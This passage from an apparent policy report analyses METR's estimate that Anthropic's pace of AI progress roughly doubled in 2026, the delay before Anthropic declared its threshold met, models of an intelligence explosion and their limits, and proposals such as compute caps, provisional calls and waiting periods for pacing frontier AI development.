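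On 5 November METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone. The estimates come from different analyses:

| Analysis | Current pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
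| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to include in the trend. The wider range comes from varying the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer 1.9 to a number well above or below it.

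Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. AECI may have understated the ability of Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the improvement since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case adding the other developers' models could distort the comparison. Only the first explanation implies that the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9 times.

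METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. If AI supplied 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues inferred.

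The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, but were trying far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff answers in informal polls averaged a twelvefold uplift, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

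### What the redactions hide

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster.

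Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, responded that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions affect the attribution to AI most. Anyone with comparable scores can argue about the AECI trend, but METR's reasons for the 80% are largely secret. Even publishing everything might not settle the matter. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

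### Reasons to doubt a doubling

The size of the speed-up depends on the earlier pace as much as on the current one. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is. Suppose Anthropic's AECI scores rose by 29 points in a year. That is 1.9 times as fast as an earlier pace of 15 points a year, but if the 15 points reflected a slow patch and the normal pace was 18, it is only 1.6 times as fast as normal.

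Part of the surplus may also come from a jump when Mythos arrived. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out, because they continued to pull away from the old trend, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted a modified version of METR's graph quite well. This was an informal exercise with trend lines that dprkay chose, but it shows how much the estimated change of pace can depend on the shape of the curve.

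Public data on the whole industry also show less acceleration. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At the start of that year, METR's estimate for models since 2024 had been 89 days. The tasks changed between the two estimates, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed, but there is no sign that the pace doubled again. Such data can't refute METR's conclusion, which concerns one company and relies partly on models that nobody outside that company can test.

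The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different doubt, about the cause of the speedup. Responding to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist compared the ECI trends of individual companies and found that the industry's 2024 speedup was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but they show a similar-looking one in late 2025, when the slope roughly doubled and then stayed about constant.

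Each company appears to have doubled its pace of improvement once, whereas two separate accelerations of the whole field should have left the best models improving four times as fast as before 2024. Few people credited AI research assistants with the 2024 doubling, since the agents of the time weren't good enough. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Anthropic might have got the same benefit from that method a year later, in which case the two accelerations in this section are the same one, seen at two companies.

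The argument shows that a company's pace can double without much help from AI, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of automation. This fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025, but it fits less well with METR's view that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Readers can't see the evidence for the second view. If the acceleration came from adopting a better training method once, Anthropic's pace should level off at the new rate, whereas if it came from AI assistance, the pace should rise further as the models improve.

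METR's result concerns benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers, and METR considers their connection with broader real-world ability uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Its policy concerns overall capabilities, so even an exact AECI multiple would not fully establish whether the company had met its threshold.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

METR published its review of the August Risk Report on the same day as its main assessment. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because a company can progress quickly with models that are not yet dangerous.

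In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quoted the filing on 6 November, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The case for Cotra's reading rests on METR's findings, which address each part of the test. METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause. The test also requires that further acceleration seem likely, and according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year.

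The case is weakest on whether the pace doubled. The main published estimate is a 1.9-fold increase, and Anthropic must compare its pace with the fastest extended pace from before AI contributed significantly. The 19 months before October 2025 may be the wrong baseline if they were unusually slow, because an earlier, faster period would give a lower multiple.

The pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect without AI, and here the wording allows two readings. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase. Hiring and other factors would then have raised the pace to about 1.2 times even without AI. On a strict reading, Anthropic should compare 1.9 with 1.2, which gives only 1.6. To reach two by this standard, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before. On a looser reading, the expected pace is just a continuation of the old trend,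 and the multiple stays at 1.9. (If progress would have slowed without AI because ideas were getting harder to find, the strict multiple would be higher.)

Anthropic has since made a formal determination in its declaration of 10 November, which Zinner reported. The declaration relied on expected progress, so it settles whether the duties attached to the threshold apply, but not whether the observed pace had doubled or in which month. Anthropic, METR and Cotra could all accept the declaration and still disagree about the event date.

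The published evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic had observed a doubling by July, but does not establish it. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic could have declared an expected doubling in August. By then its central estimate was just below twofold, it considered a higher value plausible, and its policy did not require certainty.

### How much of the delay was waiting for data

The delay at Anthropic looks like this if the faster pace began in October 2025:

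| Date in 2026 | What happened | Months since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic judges the risk from automated research very low | 4 |
| April | Mythos Preview scores 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend | 6 |
| Spring | Todd finds it too early to tell, and Greenblatt doubts a fourfold uplift | About 6 |
| 15 July | Cut-off for the models that, in METR's later view, had plausibly crossed the threshold | 9 |
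| 14 August | Anthropic reports that the speedup is "not yet" twofold | 10 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate and its review | 13 |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met | 13 |

The first nine months were mainly spent waiting for data. Even people inside the company would have struggled to show a doubling then, because they needed several models after Mythos to tell a one-time jump from a change of pace. The previous section's main example also gives nine months for a doubling, but the match is partly luck because the noise in that example was assumed.

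The other 118 days, from 15 July to 10 November, went mainly on review and publication. METR began its work four weeks after the cut-off, spent 78 days at Anthropic and published a week after leaving. Anthropic made its declaration five days later. The models that METR judged to have plausibly crossed the threshold existed by 15 July, so roughly a third of the total lag came after that.

This overstates what a quicker review could have saved, because new data arrived while METR was working. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in another model document. The estimate reached 1.9 only after METR added recent internal models. A review that ended in August would have had a weaker case for a lasting change.

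Access to unreleased models also shortened the wait for data. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, not by its public release, and could include models that Anthropic never released. In the 2024 case, Epoch AI had to wait for models to be released. This took 15 to 20 months, nearly all of it spent waiting for data, and no outside review delayed the result.

The division between the two kinds of delay depends on the October date being correct. METR thought that much of the speedup in late 2025 had causes other than AI, so the AI-driven doubling that the policy describes may have come later, as the models improved. If it came in July 2026, the lag was only four months, and review and publication took up most of it. If the observed pace had still not doubled by November, the declaration came early.

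## How much AI progress fits inside a declaration lag

A delay in declaring a milestone matters more when AI is improving faster. METR later judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold by a date 118 days before Anthropic declared it met. If Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 118 days as it would have made in more than seven months at the old pace. It would have made even more if the pace had kept rising.

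### From months of delay to months of progress

At a constant speedup multiple *s*, a lag of *L* months holds *s* × *L* months of baseline progress. (In the detection formula, *s* meant the scatter of the scores. Here it is the multiple.)

If the multiple doubles every *d* months, the pace grows throughout the lag, and adding it up gives

*baseline progress = s × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)*

where *s* is now the multiple at the event date and ln 2 is about 0.69. The table starts from a multiple of 2 and uses three lags from recession dating: the NBER's fastest call (4 months), its slowest call of a peak (12 months) and its slowest call of a trough (21 months). The entries are months of baseline progress.

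| Lag | Multiple stays at 2 | Multiple doubles every year | Multiple doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 months | 24 | 35 | 52 |
| 21 months | 42 | 82 | 179 |

Whether the multiple is rising hardly matters over a four-month lag, but it matters more than anything else over 21 months. The bottom right entry in the table is almost 15 years of progress.

At the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, 24 months of progress is 28 points. That is more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record a year later.

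### Larger accelerations are detected sooner but cost more

A dangerously large acceleration would take less time to detect than a small one, but it would not be obvious immediately. In the earlier detection formula, the time to detection falls as *D*^(−2/3), where *D* is the number of points a year by which the new pace exceeds the old one. An acceleration eight times as large therefore takes a quarter as long to detect.

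But AI pulls away from the old trend eight times as fast during that shorter time, so it makes twice as much extra progress before anyone can be confident. In general, the extra progress before detection is *D* multiplied by the detection time, and this product rises as *D*^(1/3).

The next table continues the earlier example, in which the old pace is 15 points a year. The last column adds a review that takes four months, roughly the time from the July cut-off to Anthropic's declaration. Extra progress is in months of progress at the old pace.

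| New pace | Time to detect | Extra progress before detection | Extra progress during a four-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old | 19 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 9 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 4 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 2 months | 18 months | 36 months |

The amount of AI progress made during the wait for data is only three times as large in the last row as in the first. The amount made during review rises much faster, because reviewers don't work any faster when the acceleration is larger. For a doubling, a faster review would help only a little because most of the progress happens during the wait for data, but for a tenfold acceleration most of it happens during the review.

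The tenfold row is also a little optimistic, because only one model would have come out within two months. Its score would be about 17 points above the old trend, which is plainly too far to be noise but could still be a one-off jump.

### Why the multiple might keep rising

The choice between the left and right columns of the first table depends on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The usual starting point is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which examines what would happen once AI could do every part of AI research, if the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed.

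Their toy model begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the second doubling is than the first:

- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. The workforce grows, but the ideas get harder to find even faster, and progress slows down.
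- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and the model reaches infinity after eight months.

Nobody expects the infinity. It means that something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must take over before then.

Forethought measures this balance with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At *r* = 1, the larger workforce offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and software keeps doubling at a steady rate. Progress slows when *r* is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1, because each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

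Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought thinks AI improves at roughly that rate now, with hardware growth included. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and all the doublings together would take less than three months. A committee as fast as the NBER was in 2020 would then make its announcement after the explosion had hit whatever limit stops it.

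### How large *r* is

Researchers can estimate *r* for today's human-run research by dividing the rate at which software improves by the rate at which research effort grows. For algorithms in general, Forethought puts the median improvement at 28% a year and the growth in effort at about 7%, which makes *r* about 4. The estimate is crude because the effort figure comes from counts of programmers and computer science degrees.

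Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also lists its estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better fine-tuning and new capabilities, so they put *r* at about 1 to 4. They then lower this to about 0.5 to 2, a range that includes the threshold, because the historical gains came while hardware was growing and would have been harder to find without that growth.

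A newer estimate comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's computing power alone could do the work of 2 million to 200 million of them. The central figure is 20 million, which is 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day divided by the 500,000 that a model produces on a task that takes a person a working day. By comparison, frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

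The weak point here is the computation needed to run each copy. Forethought notes that the first system to match experts might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

For *r*, Chan and colleagues use central estimates by Ho and Whitfill that range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three fields of AI research. They model software quality, *A*, as follows:

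*growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)*

Here λ measures how much progress increases with more researchers, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, *c* is a constant, and *r* is λ/β. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then makes growth 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months if the first takes 4.5 months, as it does today. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

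Most of the gain comes at the end. The first 12 months hold only about 17 months' worth of progress at today's pace, and the next five hold about two years' worth. The pace first doubles after nine months, then after another five, then after little more than two. No column of the first table captures this, because *d* keeps shrinking. A year's delay could miss most of the progress if it began a few months into the process, but would miss less if it began at the start.

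The 17-month figure is better treated as an illustration than as a forecast. The 90% intervals for *r* are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a fizzle. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that progress less than doubles because people duplicate each other's work. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

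The calculation also covers only software progress. If compute growth supplies half of baseline progress, as in Anthropic's example, and continues at its old rate, making software progress ten times as fast makes overall progress 5.5 times as fast. A year of progress at the old rate would then take over nine weeks.

However, 17 months may be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace and millions of new researchers would presumably speed up progress immediately. If they first cut the doubling time to a month, as Forethought guesses they might, a further tenfold acceleration would take less than four months.

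How soon the pace would double again matters for dating a milestone, and it depends heavily on *r*. With a λ of 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the pace doubles after about 21 months if *r* is 1.2, and after 8 months if it is 1.9. If *r* is only 1.05, it takes nearly six years. A loop that is explosive in the mathematical sense can therefore still leave a committee plenty of time to declare a milestone. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes a similar point about the whole economy, where the effect could take decades if the feedback is barely strong enough.

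All of this assumes that AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They rely here on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists, which METR (2026) introduced in a July research note.

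### Forecasts for 2027

In their 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They mean a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them had given even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

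They reached these forecasts by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, assuming AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

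Only the full model includes further acceleration from automation. The others extend recent trends, so the forecast of 2027 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion having started.

The methods are less independent than they appear in the table, because METR's report on Anthropic influenced the forecasters more than anything else did, despite its wide margin of error. The full model also has a poor recent record. Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive version, the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November was less than 4%. The team then kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure. Those histories may be right, but they were rare in the model's output, and the team had not settled why the model had been wrong.

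One variant of the model also assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. If that factor rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, it was doubling about once a year, as in the middle column of the first table. A one-year lag would then contain about three years of progress. Two uncertain estimates are a weak basis for a trend, but no published figure is much better.

### What could slow the loop down

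The most familiar objection is that faster researchers would run short of compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tested this on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024, using two versions of its model. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor.

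Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small tests can be enough. But some discoveries matter only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of compute than with a little. If researchers have been picking the easy discoveries at each new scale, then estimates based on past data will overstate what they could find with a fixed stock of chips.

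Training takes time as well. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what happens when each trip around the feedback loop has a minimum duration, which Ord calls the *generation time*. In a classic example from the 1980s, computers double in speed after two years, AI researchers running on them then need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than, say, a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and the number of doublings can't be infinite.

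If each generation brings the same percentage improvement, growth becomes exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum. Progress is then much faster than before, but its percentage growth rate stops rising. For example, if generations now take six months and can't take less than one month, progress can become at most six times as fast as it is now. A one-year lag would then contain at most six years of progress at today's pace.

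Training runs can currently take three months or more, so a year's lag might cover only four. Forethought expects companies to shorten the runs once speed matters more. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut its runs to a third of their length and still use ten times as much effective compute in each. AI can also improve between long runs, through fine-tuning or better tools. Ord thinks these quicker methods would soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stayed the same.

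Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Standard models, including the one behind the 17 months, assume that a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast.

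Trammell adds another factor, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If it improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case applies. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with all the information the others have. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so a million of them may produce far fewer than a million different ideas.

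Some research tasks may also remain too hard for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) presents a model in which weak results on one task hold back the whole project. As AI improves at the tasks it already does, the remaining tasks take up a larger share of the budget, and each further improvement helps less. If AI does 80% of the tasks infinitely well and the research budget is fixed, the model limits the speedup to 5 times under the strictest kind of bottleneck (as in Amdahl's law) and to 25 times under a milder one.

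These limits would keep a lag of months manageable only if AI stopped taking over new tasks. If AI did 95% of the tasks, the limits would rise to 20 and 400 times. Chan and colleagues cite a model of both hardware and software in which automating new tasks fast enough overcomes this kind of bottleneck.

Inventing new methods may be one of the tasks that take longest to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

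This is evidence that the loop still needs people at an important step. But it covers only one method and doesn't show much about how fast progress would be once AI could do that step too. The arguments about compute, training time and coordination are more general and would apply even to a fully automated laboratory. They make the most extreme scenarios less likely, but most of them limit how far the multiple can rise rather than keeping it near 2. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speedup, even without an explosion, would bring a decade of progress every year.

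### How long a lag people can afford

A declaration is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Suppose that when the pace first doubles, some dangerous capability is three years of baseline progress away. The time left to prepare for it is then as follows:

| Speedup multiple | Capability arrives after | Time left after a 4-month lag | Time left after a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 18 months | 14 months | 6 months |
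| Doubles every year | 12 months | 8 months | About 10 days |
| Doubles every six months | 10 months | 6 months | None |

In the first row, a one-year lag is tolerable if the response takes less than six months, which is enough time for a company to tighten its security or delay a training run. In the other two rows, a one-year lag uses up nearly all the warning time, and only a lag of a few months leaves room for even a fairly quick response. If the capability were only one year of baseline progress away, it would arrive within six months in every row, so a one-year lag would always be too long.

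Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. The speed of a response also depends on the kind of threat. AI can help defenders find and fix software flaws about as fast as it helps attackers exploit them, though organisations may be slow to install the fixes. It could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. A declaration lag that is acceptable for cyberattacks may therefore be much too long for pandemics.

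Society might keep the pace of AI progress roughly steady by reacting to it. Forethought compares this to the pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell. This works only if the signal arrives before the situation has changed greatly. Governments had infection figures within days or weeks. If declarations lag by a year and the pace of AI progress doubles every six months, governments would be responding to a pace that had since quadrupled.

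Measuring for longer would not reveal in time which row of the table applies, either. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after fits an explosive process, but also one that keeps speeding up without ever reaching a mathematical infinity. The outcome depends on how returns and generation times behave later, at levels of ability nobody has yet observed. Small differences near the threshold lead to very different futures, and the available measurements are noisy. A committee could therefore be quite sure that the pace had doubled and still not know whether it had 18 months left or 10.

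## Ways to act before the date is settled

Companies and governments can take some precautions before anyone knows for certain that AI has passed a milestone. Under some proposals, they would act on weaker evidence than a formal declaration needs, or on evidence combined with a forecast. Other proposals use rules that apply whatever the pace of progress, so no one needs to establish whether AI has passed the milestone.

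### Provisional calls

A declaration usually both starts precautions and fixes a date for the record. A provisional call separates the two by starting measures once a speedup looks likely. These measures are cheap and easy to undo, such as an outside review or more frequent testing. Assessors can then take as long as they need to settle the formal date.

In the earlier example of a doubled pace with eight models a year, accepting odds of 20 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1 raises the alarm only about two months sooner. A provisional call saves more time by not waiting for the review, which took about four months in Anthropic's case. Acting at lower odds also leads to more false alarms. By Lorden's result, a company that acts at 20 to 1 could face one for every 20 models, or every two and a half years, while a standard of 1,000 to 1 keeps them at least 125 years apart on average.

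*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposed something close to a provisional call. It says a company that makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months should pause, at least temporarily, while it works out whether AI is the cause and whether progress will slow down again. The company could later reverse the pause, but pausing would be expensive.

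Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an informal call of this kind in September 2026, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. Anthropic made its formal declaration in November. METR made another informal call when it judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Neither statement triggered the duties in Anthropic's policy, and a provisional call changes little unless people have agreed in advance what it will trigger.

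Whether a call goes out also depends on which index it uses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that the evidence conflicted in August 2026. Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup. Of the two, only Anthropic's benchmarks would have triggered a call.

### Adding a forecast

Climate scientists have a similar problem with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. They usually judge warming by a 20-year average, so that a few hot years don't count as exceeding the limit. The crossing date is the middle of the first 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C, so nobody can confirm it until about ten years later. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office and colleagues proposed averaging the last ten years of observations with a forecast for the next ten, which centres the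 average on the present. Each year, a new observation replaces one of the forecasts, so errors can be detected.

Anthropic's "observe or expect" test also lets a forecast count, but it has no formula for doing so. A stricter version might average the pace of progress over the last six months with the pace forecast for the next six. If progress has been 1.6 times as fast as the baseline and is forecast to be 2.4 times as fast, the average is 2, and the company would declare a doubling six months before it had a full year of data.

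The weakness is that the forecast can determine the result. If reasonable forecasts for the next six months range from 1.6 to 3.2, the average could be anything from 1.6 to 2.4. Climate scientists are better placed to forecast because warming over a decade depends largely on slow physical processes that they have modelled for a long time. AI forecasters have no comparable record, and the AI Futures Project's model assigned a low probability to the speedup that METR found less than three months later.

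Davidson recommends that companies forecast their own pace of progress, including how fast they could go if they put everything into capabilities or trained a model with ten times the compute. If companies filed these forecasts with an auditor, they would build up a track record, and outsiders would eventually know how much weight to give their forecasts.

### Earlier or simpler thresholds

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. Davidson gives a detailed example, with a warning level when AI speeds up software progress to twice its 2020–23 pace and a danger level at three times that pace. At the danger level, a company that used to take 12 months to halve the compute needed to train a given model would take four.

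These figures are for software alone. In Anthropic's example, where compute supplies half of baseline progress, tripling software progress doubles overall progress. Davidson's danger level is therefore roughly the same as Anthropic's threshold of doubled overall progress, and the warning comes at about 1.5 times the baseline overall pace. Anthropic's estimate had reached 1.5 times by September 2026, two months before the company declared the threshold met, though the baseline years differ.

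Davidson counts progress over 18 months so that a short lucky period doesn't set off the warning. If it is highly likely that AI is the cause, luck is a less plausible explanation, and Davidson would accept one year's worth of progress in six months. The choice of window makes a large difference:

| Software progress | Warning with an 18-month window | Warning with a 6-month window |
|---|---|---|
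| Suddenly doubles | After 18 months | After 6 months |
| Suddenly triples | After 9 months | After 3 months |
| Speeds up steadily, doubling its pace every year | After 20 months, at 3.2 times the old pace | After 15 months, at 2.4 times |

In the last row, the pace reaches the danger level after 19 months. The warning comes a month too late with the 18-month window and four months early with the shorter one. Measuring every two months, as Davidson suggests, could delay each warning by up to two months. The 18-month window is therefore a poor early warning unless the acceleration is very gradual.

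Lowering the threshold also makes it harder to measure. With the noise in the earlier example, a rise to 1.5 times the old pace takes about 14 months to detect, compared with 9 for a doubling. A lower threshold helps only if progress passes it well before reaching the higher one.

Davidson expected trouble with sudden accelerations and added a test of what models can do. A company might choose ten AI research tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them alone won't speed up research much. The test only has to rule out a large speedup, not measure its size. If a model can do five of the tasks, the company pauses, gives the model to a small number of staff, and measures how much it helps them. If the company then decides to go ahead, it reconsiders the decision every month for six months.

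A deliberately cautious test gives an answer as soon as the model is ready, but it will often raise false alarms, and the company must keep making harder tests. Simple thresholds may also miss what people are worried about. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an AI researcher from a survey of 25 who thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

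### Rules that need no declaration

A company can also follow some rules all the time. Davidson suggests that the company work out how fast it can improve its AI without outpacing its safety processes, then commit to that speed limit. Faster progress might leave too little time, for instance, for the company to rerun tests or for whistleblowers to come forward. The company could exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

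A limit on the pace of progress has the same measurement problem as a threshold, since a company could break it for months without knowing. Limits on inputs avoid this problem. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes starting with regular reports of how much compute each company uses for AI research, safety research and customers, which outside auditors would check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would then cap the share that goes to improving capabilities, which falls from 64% to 19% in the paper's illustration. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough by itself, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

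The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes another version. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. They would have to publish the safety work, including nearly all the code. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of that research but share the benefit with its competitors.

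Bodkin and colleagues propose a check on people instead of compute. An auditor picks an important piece of research, and the staff responsible must explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. The check guards against AI doing research that nobody at the company understands, which can happen however fast the research moves. The check wouldn't necessarily slow a company whose staff understood their work.

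IFP's recommendations are milder. It wants measures that would be useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous, starting with public reporting by companies and at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These measures would give officials better information but wouldn't by themselves slow AI development.

Permanent rules have two general weaknesses. They burden everyone from the first day, whether or not progress accelerates, and companies can get around them. Under a compute cap, for example, a company might have a customer generate training data and then buy it back, so the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data.

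### Waiting before a new model does research

AI research has a feedback loop in which new models help improve later ones, so another approach is to delay that use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

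Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own, and will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

A wait sets in with every new frontier model, so nobody has to determine whether progress has sped up. It also has more effect when progress is accelerating. With a wait of *W* days, researchers always work with AI as it was *W* days earlier. If AI's help doubles the pace of progress every *d* days, the direct loss of speed is

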